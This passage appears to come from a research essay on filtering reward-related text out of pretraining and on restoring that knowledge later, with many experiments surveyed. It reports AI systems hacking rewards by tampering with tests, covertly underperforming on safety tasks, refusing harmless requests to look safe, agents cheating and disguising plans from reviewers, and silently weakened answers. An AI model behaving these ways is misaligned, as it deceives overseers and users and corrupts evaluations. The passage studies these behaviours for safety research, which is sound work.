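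Some of the controls in this experiment are standard in machine learning. Ward and colleagues trained one version without the monitor, so every answer updated both adapters, and another only on the separate tasks. A filtered researcher would probably think of both. Other controls come from the literature that a filter would remove. In inoculation prompting, for example, developers tell the model during training that it may misbehave, then drop the instruction when they use it. A researcher who didn't know this technique could not tell whether GRAFT was any better.

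The most important control is also the easiest to leave out. Ward and colleagues measured puzzle-solving in a version of the environment where hacking is impossible, and checked solutions with a second test that the model could not edit. Researchers would build these checks only if they suspected that a solution could pass the first test without solving the puzzle.

The results would also be easy to misread. With a penalty, the model never swapped the test, so the monitor found nothing, but the model removed the number check in about 26% of attempts. Ward and colleagues warn that a practitioner might wrongly conclude that this model doesn't hack. After GRAFT's deletion step, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more of the clean puzzles than it had before training. Before that step, however, it swapped the test in up to 38% of attempts.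 A researcher who relied only on the monitor would have kept the model with the penalty and might have stopped the GRAFT run early.

GRAFT is still a long way from everyday use. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties fail, gave the monitors simple blind spots, and often found that GRAFT did worse than a penalty on the intended task. But they also tested filtering, using Qwen3-32B and records of coding work, half of which contained reward hacking. After fine-tuning on only the records without hacking, the model hacked on roughly 30% of tasks when asked to, about the same as before fine-tuning. The version trained with GRAFT, which had seen labelled examples of hacking, never hacked when asked.

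The experiment used only one training run per method and tested fine-tuning, not pretraining. The differences between methods were unclear when the model wasn't asked to hack. Still, perfect removal left the model as willing to hack on request as before, while labelled examples gave developers something they could isolate and delete.

### Judging whether a fix works

Knowing how a score can mislead is most useful at the end of a project, when someone has to decide whether the fix worked. Chen and colleagues ran a larger test in which twelve agents spent a week making a 32-billion-parameter model safer on ten kinds of harm at once. An automated audit scored each version in simulated conversations. The highest-scoring version got 48.02, but they rejected it because it refused harmless requests too often, as did 69 of the 73 versions they rejected. The best version they accepted scored 21.61.

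Chen and colleagues had added the check for refusals in advance because refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. They also checked for nonsense, since an audit would find nothing harmful in it. A researcher trained on the filtered data might well think to check for refusals, because users often complain about chatbots that refuse too much. The check for nonsense is less obvious, and a researcher who left out both would have reported a much larger improvement.

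Choosing too few benchmarks causes similar problems. In one run, Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). This mistake is close to ordinary overfitting, so general machine-learning knowledge would be enough to prevent it.

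The researcher may also have to review other agents' work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. This looks like replication, which is good scientific practice, and a reviewer needs some statistics to see why keeping only the best result is wrong. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The monitor's instructions listed ten named kinds of cheating, including changing the scoring code and training a model to write text that manipulates a judge. A reviewer trained on the filtered data would have trouble writing that list, though it could use it.

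All these checks need a measure of success that people have chosen in advance, which much alignment research lacks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research on vague, hard-to-check questions could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a model was aligned when it wasn't. This could happen even if the agents sabotaged nothing. Knowing many ways a result can look better than it is gives a researcher some protection against such errors, and filtering out text about reward would weaken that protection.

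### Tice's concern and the case for documents

Tice, whose own proposal is much narrower, argues that broadly removing text about misalignment would sharply worsen models' understanding of AI, which would harm automated alignment research and policy advice. For example, if an official asked whether to trust a company's safety tests, a model that didn't know AI systems can behave differently when tested might say yes.

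The concern is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. Tice and colleagues tested their filtered model on seven benchmarks, none of which measures understanding of AI. The concern also applies less to a filter for reward-related text, which would leave in much writing about deception, power seeking and AI policy. Some alignment research hardly needs the removed text. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

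Tice's concern is arguably weaker if a capable model could work out most of what it needs and read the rest on the job, as human researchers learn their fields by reading. Chen and colleagues' agents also relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach from a single 2023 paper. Without internet access, agents given a prepared literature survey closed 29.4% of the gap, compared with 20.7% for agents without one. These were single runs, and repeated runs differed by more than that, so it is uncertain whether the survey helped. Starting from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference in 30 runs, which suggests that the agents didn't need much expert guidance.

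However, these agents had ordinary pretraining, and so presumably did the models that wrote the survey. They knew what to search for and could judge which papers mattered. A filtered agent with the right paper would probably understand why a penalty can teach undetectable hacks, since the argument is only a paragraph long. It is less clear that the agent would look for that paper after its penalty appeared to work. Documents therefore seem most likely to help with designing training, where the researcher knows the problem, and least likely to help with noticing a problem that nobody has pointed out.

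### Low scores may not mean missing knowledge

Measuring any of these losses has become harder, because a model can do badly at safety research despite having the necessary knowledge. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a report in which OpenAI gave Astra matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Since the tasks were otherwise matched, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic.

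A comparison of filtered and unfiltered models could easily go wrong for this reason. In the table below, the first row has Astra's figures and the second has invented ones.

| Model | Safety framing | Capabilities framing |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 10% | 16% |
| Filtered | 11% | 12% |

The filtered model is 4 points worse under the capabilities framing, but someone who looked only at the safety framing would conclude that filtering did no harm or even helped slightly. The results could differ in this way if the filtered model had lost some skill but also failed to recognise the tasks as safety research, and so didn't hold back. Conversely, if filtering somehow made a model more hesitant about safety tasks, its low scores would look like lost knowledge.

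Researchers can reduce the problem by giving both models every task under both framings and including some tasks that need no knowledge of reward. Reading the models' reasoning probably won't be enough. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers first noticed the behaviour, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it as misalignment.

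## Can the missing knowledge be restored, and what follows if it can?

The losses in all three jobs would matter less if a developer could easily restore the missing knowledge. A filtered model could regain it from documents it reads while working, from fine-tuning, from continued pretraining on the removed text, or from its own experience during reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested a version of each, though apparently never on a model filtered for reward-related text. Most wanted to know how easily an attacker could undo a safety filter, but a developer can also use their results to estimate how much effort a repair would take.

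### Documents supplied with the task

EleutherAI tested the first route with 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote each question from the abstract of a biology paper. The models answered the questions both from memory and with the abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when they had the abstract, so the filtered models could use the missing knowledge without further training.

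The test was easy, though, because EleutherAI had asked for questions that a non-expert would struggle with alone but find trivial with the abstract. A filtered model can evidently find a fact in a text on a subject it barely knows, so it could probably also copy GRPO's advantage formula from a guide into a program. Working out why a reward keeps climbing while the answers get worse is harder, because even if the guide lists six possible causes, the model still has to decide which one fits the training run.

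A model also uses computing power every time it reads a document. Suppose a guide to graders is 10,000 tokens long and an agent reads it at the start of each task. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computing power as reading it, so fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, the amount EleutherAI used in the experiments below, takes about as much as reading the guide 91,500 times. A company whose agents handle more grader tasks than that would save money by training the knowledge in, if the training worked as well as the guide.

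EleutherAI stopped its models from using the abstracts by adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. This failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model on the subject and gave it the abstract. A developer who wants a filtered model to work on graders would not want circuit breaking, because it would stop the model from learning from the guide.

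In 2026, one of the project's lead researchers wrote that the original paper had been too optimistic about filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, because an attacker can still fine-tune the model or supply the missing documents. The paper had argued that supplying the documents would give an attacker little extra help, since anyone who could find them could also read them. The researcher now considers that argument mistaken because it was based on the chatbots of 2025. People who already know how to program still get a great deal of help from agents that run their experiments around the clock.

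The same reasoning applies to legitimate users. An engineer who understands RLHF and has already identified the problem could give a filtered agent a short guide and still save days of work.

### Training on the removed subject

Fine-tuning and continued pretraining both change the model's weights. Fine-tuning is usually a short training run on selected material, while continued pretraining restores a larger body of text. The distinction is loose, and in the main experiments here, models were all trained to predict text or sequences from the missing subject.

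EleutherAI fine-tuned its filtered models on the documents about biological threats that it had used to build its blocklist, going through them twice. After about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the models knew more about the subject, but still less than the unfiltered model, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge. A model trained without text about reward would therefore probably not learn about graders from fine-tuning for unrelated work.

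Another EleutherAI experiment suggests that test scores can overstate how much knowledge a model has recovered. The researchers trained models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, expecting this to suppress the knowledge further, but the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the test. Similarly, a model trained without text about reward could score better on a quiz about reward models after a short additional training run and still be unable to repair one.

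Recovery was much faster in a study of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with viral proteins removed. It then trained these models on the removed sequences and measured how much computing they needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

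Recovery was most expensive for the 3-billion-parameter model, which took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. It cost less for smaller models. Recovery did only slight damage elsewhere. In the 650-million-parameter models, error on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, compared with a viral gap of 0.36 to 0.44 before recovery.

When Maiwald and colleagues trained the recovered model further on laboratory measurements, its predictions for viral proteins were almost exactly as good as the unfiltered model's. The filtered model remained behind after the same training. Training the filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations, though an unfiltered model given the same training stayed ahead. If language models behave similarly, training on ordinary software testing might restore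 part of a filtered model's skill with graders.

Proteins are very different from RLHF, and the protein models were retrained on sequences from the same viral families as those in the test. Maiwald and colleagues describe EleutherAI's models as having recovered fully within 305 million tokens, a fuller recovery than EleutherAI reported. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that fine-tuning rapidly restored excluded knowledge in some cases.

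The amount of text needed to restore the knowledge depends on the kind of filter. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. In the largest models, recovery took about twice as much text after loss masking as after document filtering, and nearly nine times as much after token removal. A developer who expects to restore the knowledge later might therefore prefer a document filter, but it would do more damage to the model's other abilities in the meantime.

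It is unclear whether larger models need proportionally less training to restore the missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of training tokens rose with size. The two results may not conflict. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so the share could fall even while the amount of compute rose. Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens.

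Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release a filtered model and efficiently train another copy on the removed content for trusted users. They base this on an appendix experiment in which they varied when filtering began during pretraining. Starting 40% of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective, so the models had evidently learned a lot of medicine by then. But those models saw the medical text before filtering began, whereas a repaired model would see it after filtered pretraining. The fine-tuning experiment supports the suggestion more directly.

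### The price of a repair at a large company

A developer has one advantage over an attacker: it already has the removed text. EleutherAI argues that good data may be a bigger obstacle to attackers than computing power, and notes that the biothreat documents and tests it used cost more than $200,000 to make. The developer's filter has already sorted the corpus, although much of what it removed may be harmless and need sorting again.

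The protein figures allow a very rough estimate of the computing cost. Scaling the $79 repair from 3 billion parameters to 500 billion, about the size of Beam, gives around $13,000 for the same number of tokens. Ten times as many tokens would cost about $130,000. The estimate assumes that every parameter is active for every token, and that a huge language model relearns like a small protein model, which nobody has shown.

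Even $130,000 is small compared with the cost of post-training. Beam's main reinforcement learning run took roughly four weeks on 10,500 processors, which would cost about $28 million at the same $4 per processor-hour. It therefore matters more whether the developer has to repeat that run.

If the developer restores the text before post-training, the model goes through reinforcement learning with the knowledge the filter was meant to withhold. Restoring it afterwards requires extra training, which may damage the finished assistant, as it did EleutherAI's Qwen model. Continued pretraining takes little compute only if a short round of training on ordinary conversations can repair the damage.

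### What reinforcement learning teaches

Reinforcement learning can also restore some of the knowledge without anyone intending it. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, a model could earn reward by solving a number puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. The researchers used a separate, exact test to see whether the model had solved the original puzzle, and did not use that test in training.

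Of eight off-the-shelf models, only two learned to tamper during reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzle. Their pretraining data presumably included plenty of text about reward hacking, so such text was evidently not enough to make them tamper here.

A small number of examples changed this. The researchers asked OpenAI's o4-mini for solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, nearly 190, had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning on this set, several previously honest models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking in 96% of attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

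To separate the effect of the cheating examples from that of the amount of data, the researchers also fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions, replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the honest ones with hacks. Models trained on a larger share of hacks started hacking earlier. At 5% (100 examples), Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19%, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher shares. Llama 3.2 3B reached roughly 80% at all three shares.

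A pretraining filter would have missed these examples, because they were added during fine-tuning and were another model's attempts at a puzzle, which did not need to mention reward. The developer would have to check that each solution was honest, since checking only that it passed the tests let hacks into the training data. A filtered model might still learn more slowly from such examples than an unfiltered one. *Countdown-Code* did not test this, because it used only models with ordinary pretraining.

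The models also learned little that an engineer could use. Qwen2.5-7B settled almost entirely on one way of tampering, and a smaller model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone settled on another. In some models, honest performance fell as hacking rose. The hacking also spread to other coding benchmarks. None of this would teach a model to fit a reward model or recognise a hack in someone else's transcript. A developer who relied on this training could end up with a model that exploits graders but can't explain or repair them.

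### Can a developer restore the skill and keep the protection?

The easier the knowledge is to restore, the less lasting damage a filter does to the model's skills, but the less protection it gives. If $100 and a day of training can restore a filtered model's engineering skill, anyone with the model's weights and suitable text can undo the safeguard with the same money and time. However, the filter is mainly meant to limit the model's knowledge of reward during training and safety tests. The model normally cannot fine-tune itself, so it matters when the knowledge is restored and who decides to restore it.

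| Route | What comes back | How long it lasts | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Facts and methods in those documents | The current task | The developer or user, or the agent if it can search the web |
| Fine-tuning | Part or all of the subject | Until further training changes it | Whoever can train the model |
| Continued pretraining | Nearly all of the measured skill, in protein models | Until further training changes it | Whoever can train the model |
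| Reinforcement learning | Ways to exploit particular graders | Until further training changes it | Nobody, unless the developer catches it |

Restoring the knowledge through documents offers the best chance of keeping some protection, because a developer could leave them out during reinforcement learning and supply them later for jobs that need them. A coding assistant asked to strengthen a test suite, for example, may need only a page of common shortcuts. The developer could also restore the knowledge in a second version of the model and keep the first one filtered.

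This creates a problem for safety testing, because a developer who tests the model without the documents and then deploys it with them has tested a different situation from the real one. Small additions to a prompt can matter a great deal, as peralice's one-line announcement of a benchmark did. The developer should therefore also test the model with the documents it will use at work, but this brings back some of the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out of the tests. The problem is smaller with a narrow filter, because a guide to reward models can explain the methods without describing the company's own safety tests.

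Whether documents can restore skill without encouraging hacking also depends on the difference between knowledge and disposition. EleutherAI speculates that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small part of the corpus, but poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. In support, it found that filtered models from *Safety Pretraining* did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and that prompts containing many examples of bad behaviour could still make them misbehave.

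If the same distinction applies to reward, a filter can remove knowledge of a company's grader, but the willingness to take shortcuts is a disposition that may survive. Supplying a guide would then restore useful skill without making the model much more willing to cheat, but the filter would not have removed much of that willingness either. However, Hu and colleagues found that training on documents about reward hacking made some models hack a few percentage points more often. Putting a document in the prompt has an advantage over training on it because the model's weights stay unchanged.

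That advantage could disappear if a company later trains on its agents' transcripts, as companies often do with good solutions. The transcripts may include the guide or solutions influenced by it, so the company would need to screen them first. The 190 cheating solutions in *Countdown-Code* show that even a small amount of contamination can matter, although those were examples of cheating and a guide would mostly contain explanations.

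Supplied documents therefore seem most promising for a coding assistant or engineer with a bounded task. An alignment researcher often has to notice the problem first, so it would probably need the knowledge in its weights. The developer would then have to give up most of the filter's protection for that model.

### Would a filtered model respond worse to its own hacks?

Some people in alignment research also object to filtering because they expect a filtered model to learn worse lessons from the hacks it is rewarded for. They accept that a model that has never read about reward hacking may hack less often, but imperfect graders will probably reward some hacks eventually. A broad filter would remove much of what people have written about whether an AI system's actions are good or bad. Without that text, the model may draw the wrong conclusion about what kind of system it is, and be less likely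 to notice a hack and correct itself.

This is an opinion, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on filtered models. The nearest evidence is a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which learning to hack led to broader misalignment. When they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but its later misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

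The result supports the part of the objection that says context matters, because the same behaviour did much less damage when the model had a different account of what it meant. But the useful context was an instruction given during training. The synthetic documents in *Shallow Beliefs* contained a similar idea and did not stop misalignment from spreading. A developer may therefore be able to supply the necessary context through such an instruction, even if the pretraining data lacked it.

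A filtered model might understand the instruction well, since permission to take shortcuts is an ordinary idea and the corpus would still contain many stories about games, exams and workplace rules. It might also treat hacking as less significant than an unfiltered model does, because it would never have read that hacking is a sign of a dangerous AI. Or it might interpret the hack through the nearest ideas it still has, such as fraud and sabotage, and generalise to worse behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their model knowledge of hacking strategies, so their results can't show which is more likely.

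A simple calculation shows how much less a filtered model would need to hack if the instruction did not help it. Let $h$ be the rate of hacking in training and $g$ the amount of later misalignment that each unit of hacking causes. If the relationship is proportional, which is a simplification, then

$$\text{later misalignment} = h \times g$$

The instruction reduces $g$ to between 10% and 25% of its former value. If a filtered model gained nothing from the instruction but otherwise generalised like an unfiltered one, it would have to hack only a tenth to a quarter as often to be as safe as an unfiltered model given the instruction. That is a lot to expect from filtering, since even Hu's "always hacks" documents only about doubled the rate of hacking in the two most capable models, and post-training removed most of that increase. If the instruction works equally well on both models, filtering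 only has to reduce hacking slightly to help.

There is even less evidence on self-correction. Longpre's experiment on toxic language suggests that a model trained with fewer bad examples may be worse at recognising them. Rathi and Radford had a more encouraging result when they trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed then refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. But the model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

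A developer might similarly teach a filtered coding assistant to stop and ask for help whenever a task involves a grader. That could prevent some hacks, but Rathi and Radford think their model mainly learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar material. A model employed as a machine-learning engineer would work on graders all day and couldn't stop at every one. It would need to distinguish repairing a test from weakening it, the kind of fine distinction that their filtered models had difficulty making within medicine.

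Researchers could test the objection with four groups of models. Two groups would be pretrained on filtered data and two on unfiltered data, and one group in each pair would be told during reinforcement learning that hacking is acceptable. All four groups should train until they hack equally often. Otherwise, the filtered models might look safer only because they had hacked less. The researchers would then remove the instruction and measure misalignment on unrelated tasks and how often each model reports or undoes its own hacks. If the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones when trained without the instruction, but equally well when trained with it, developers could make up for the missing text with a line in the training prompt.

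## Could filtered and unfiltered versions divide the work?

A developer could also keep two versions of a model. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, suggested making the default model ignorant of AI safety and evaluation methods and using a knowledgeable version only when needed. His suggestion covers more than reward-related text, but the same arrangement would work with a narrower filter. Most coding and engineering tasks need no knowledge of reward, so the filtered version could handle them, and the developer could watch the unfiltered one more closely.

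### Which version would do which job?

This is one way to assign the three jobs, based on the skills each task uses. Nobody appears to have tried it.

| Job | Filtered version | Unfiltered version | A mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | New features, debugging, ordinary tests | Scripts that score a model's output | A test suite that someone later turns into a grader |
| Machine-learning engineer | Infrastructure, data preparation, supervised fine-tuning | Graders, reward models, reinforcement learning | A crash inside a reinforcement learning job |
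| Automated alignment researcher | Some work on jailbreaks, privacy and social bias | Reward hacking, sycophancy, judging whether a fix worked | A jailbreak study in which the score rises because the model refuses everything |

Mixed cases are the hardest to divide between the two versions. Suppose a teacher asks a coding assistant for a program that marks homework. The filtered version writes one that accepts any answer containing the right number, which is good enough for a class of thirty. An hour later the teacher asks for the program to report the fraction of correct answers instead of a list, and then to run on 10,000 answers written by a language model. The assistant is now building a grader for model output, though nothing in the first request indicated this.

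An unfiltered version brought in at the third request would have to review the whole session, because the weakness is in code from the first hour. The developer would also need to check for a change of task at every step, since a check on the opening request alone would have passed this session.

### Two pretraining runs, or one that branches late

Pretraining two models from scratch gives the cleanest separation, because the filtered one never trains on the removed text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call separately trained models a gold standard for controlling access to dangerous skills, but consider them far too expensive for frontier models. Their experiments compared five versions, so separate runs took five times as much computing as one. A developer who wants only two versions would pay about twice as much as for one, which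 is a lot to spend on a safeguard of uncertain value.

Branching late takes much less compute. The developer pretrains one model on filtered data, copies it, and trains the copy on the removed text, mixing in ordinary text so that the copy doesn't lose other skills. The copy can be a complete second model, or the developer can freeze the original and train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, which lets both versions run from one set of main weights.

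Roland and colleagues tested both kinds of branch on models with 800 million parameters. Both came close to the results of separate pretraining runs while using the same total training compute as a single ordinary model. However, each removed subject had only about 40 million tokens, and Roland and colleagues warn that small amounts of text favour adapters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that adding knowledge after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start.

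Another result suggests that the branch could be very short. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. It needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly 0.0005% of its pretraining, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This probably overstates how easily medical knowledge returns. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so the fine-tuned one could catch up partly by learning the style of medical papers. A branch that learned only the style of papers on reward models would not help an engineer.

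Post-training may add more to the cost than the branch does. A developer who branches before post-training has to pay for reinforcement learning twice, while branching afterwards puts the finished assistant at the same risk as any late repair.

### Knowledge in removable parameters

A developer can also use a technique called gradient routing to train one model on everything and keep the sensitive knowledge in parameters that can be switched off. During training, a program calculates a gradient for each parameter, which shows how to change that parameter to reduce the model's error. If the program sets the gradient to zero for a particular document, the parameter learns nothing from it, so the developer can control which parameters learn the sensitive material. *Gradient Routing*, a talk on the method, explains that penalising the model instead may teach it to hide a skill while keeping it.

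Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserved some of the parameters in each layer for the subject they wanted to remove. Documents labelled as belonging to that subject changed only those parameters. For a sample of documents labelled as ordinary, the researchers switched the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. All other documents trained the whole model as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The two versions are the model before and after this step.

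Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the method that Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, adds new parts instead of reserving existing ones. A language model's layers contain blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately. GRAM keeps a large core MLP in every layer and adds a small module for each sensitive subject. With a single module for reward-related text, the output of the block would be

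$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + m \, E_{\text{reward}}(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the block's input, each $E$ is a part of the network, and $m$ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. The following table applies the settings from the 800-million-parameter experiments to this imaginary reward module. "Core" here includes all the parameters that the versions share.

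| Training text | Parts switched on | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 80% of the time | Core | Core |
| Ordinary, 20% of the time | Core and one module chosen at random | Both |
| Reward-related, half the time | Core and reward module | Reward module only |
| Reward-related, half the time | Core and reward module | Both |
| Unlabelled | Core and every module | All of them |

The second row trains the core to work whether or not a module is on. The fourth lets some of the sensitive knowledge into the core, because a module that never trains together with the core learns its subject less well. The developer has to balance the model's skill in that subject when the module is on against how much sensitive knowledge remains when it is off.

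Roland and colleagues measured the result with a compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of compute slowdown. A ratio of 0.6 corresponds to 60% of an ordinary model's training. Their first test used children's stories, with a few topics assigned to modules. When they switched off the module for stories about deadlines, the ratio for those stories was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without them. Ratios for the topics they kept were around 0.95 with either method. At 0.61, the model still had some ability with deadline stories, but these have a lot in common with other stories. The gap widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

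In further tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, GRAM again came close to matching separate training runs, using about the same training compute as one ordinary model. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish and biology, and their method slowed general learning by about 5% or 6%. Nobody appears to have applied either method to reward-related text. The nearest case is GRAFT, which uses the same principle during reinforcement learning to isolate reward hacks that a monitor has caught.

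Imperfect labels are the best reason to try GRAM on reward-related text. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. Filtering leaves unlabelled documents in the training data, so the model learns from them. With GRAM, a module that already specialises in a subject seems to absorb most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled documents. In one of Shilov's experiments, the rest of the model learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000.

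Across several such tests on their largest bilingual model, between 0.5% and 2% of the missed text leaked in this sense. If a filter missed 500 million tokens of reward-related text, at the same rates they would have the effect of 2.5 to 10 million. But Spanish is easy to tell from English, whereas a grader and a unit test can be nearly identical, so the reward module might absorb a lot of ordinary software testing. Switching it off would then make the coding assistant worse at writing tests, as an imprecise filter would. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a wanted skill and an unwanted one overlap this much, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

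GRAM would suit the three jobs well because several modules can be on at once without interfering with each other, whereas LoRA adapters generally did worse in combination. A developer could use three modules, for explanations, working code and accounts of reward hacking. A coding assistant might have only the working code module on, an engineer might also have explanations, and an alignment researcher would have all three. One training run would then provide eight combinations. This is speculative, because the three kinds of text overlap much more than virology and Lisp do.

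Post-training is a bigger uncertainty. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or RLHF would strengthen or erode the separation. Running reinforcement learning with the reward module on would defeat the purpose of the separation. If the module is off, the model learns to be an assistant without it, and switching the module on later creates a combination that has had no post-training. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

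### A token that marks a separate mode

Geodesic Research has tried to keep a model's knowledge together and separate only its behaviour. In a comment on their earlier filtering work, Tice and colleagues suggest that a model could learn about AI systems from unfiltered text and still adopt a completely unrelated persona. Training would attach that persona to a special token, a new symbol in the model's vocabulary with no prior meaning.

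In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on a 120-billion-parameter model. They midtrained it on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents and the same amount of ordinary text. The documents described AI systems that may behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, but behave well outside it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice with the token in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), and tested it without the token.

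The model gave bad advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model with the same fine-tuning but no special midtraining. On a wider set of tests for misaligned behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German, carried over to ordinary use, as the researchers had hoped.

That last result makes the method poorly suited to dividing knowledge. It confines bad behaviour to the special mode but leaves everything harmless available in both modes. A textbook account of RLHF is harmless, so the default version would presumably still know how graders work and would only be less inclined to misbehave.

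The separation between the two versions is also imperfect. When O'Brien and colleagues told the model in ordinary English that it was "in quarantine mode", the rate of bad advice rose from 21% to 51%. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised the rate. A coding assistant sees "sandbox" all the time, because programmers use it for any isolated place to run code.

The method was also unreliable at other model sizes, with no consistent effect at 30 billion parameters and mixed effects at 550 billion. Increasing the synthetic text from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the 120-billion-parameter model behave worse. Telling a model during fine-tuning that it is supposed to give dangerous advice worked at least as well in most comparisons and needs no midtraining, though the special token gave more consistent results in one reinforcement learning test. None of these experiments trained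 a model to hack its reward. *Shallow Beliefs* did, without success, and diluting its synthetic documents with 90% or 99% ordinary text slightly raised the misalignment scores.

| Method | Training cost for two versions | What differs between the versions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pretraining runs | About double | All the weights | Strong for other subjects, in models up to 6.9 billion parameters |
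| One late branch | Slightly more than one run | A second copy or a small adapter | Close to separate runs; adapters tested up to 5 billion parameters |
| Removable parameters | About one run, or 5–6% more | A few parameters that the developer can switch off | Close to separate runs up to 5 billion parameters; effect of post-training unknown |
| Special token | One run plus a short midtraining stage | Behaviour only | Worked at 120 billion parameters, unreliable at other sizes |

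The table leaves out post-training. A late branch looks like the best first choice for most developers, because it uses familiar tools and the developer can abandon it without losing the filtered model. Removable parameters would be more attractive if labelling proves to be the main difficulty, but an accurate labeller would remove most of their advantage.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic already offers two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards on what they will help with. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that Fable gives the public access to a Mythos-level model, but uses a weaker model, Opus 4.8, for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying Fable.

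Anthropic also restricted help with building frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, which gives pretraining pipelines, training across many machines and AI chip design as examples. Anthropic says it did this because recent models can speed up their own development. At first the restriction was invisible. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage saying that Fable would not switch to another model for these requests. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable less effective through methods such as changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity.

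Fortune (2026) reported a major backlash within hours of the release, because users could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. According to Willison, flagged requests would now openly fall back to Opus 4.8. A developer with a filtered and an unfiltered version should likewise show which one is answering. An engineer who doesn't know that the answer comes from the filtered version might take its failure to mention a faulty grader as a sign that the grader is fine.

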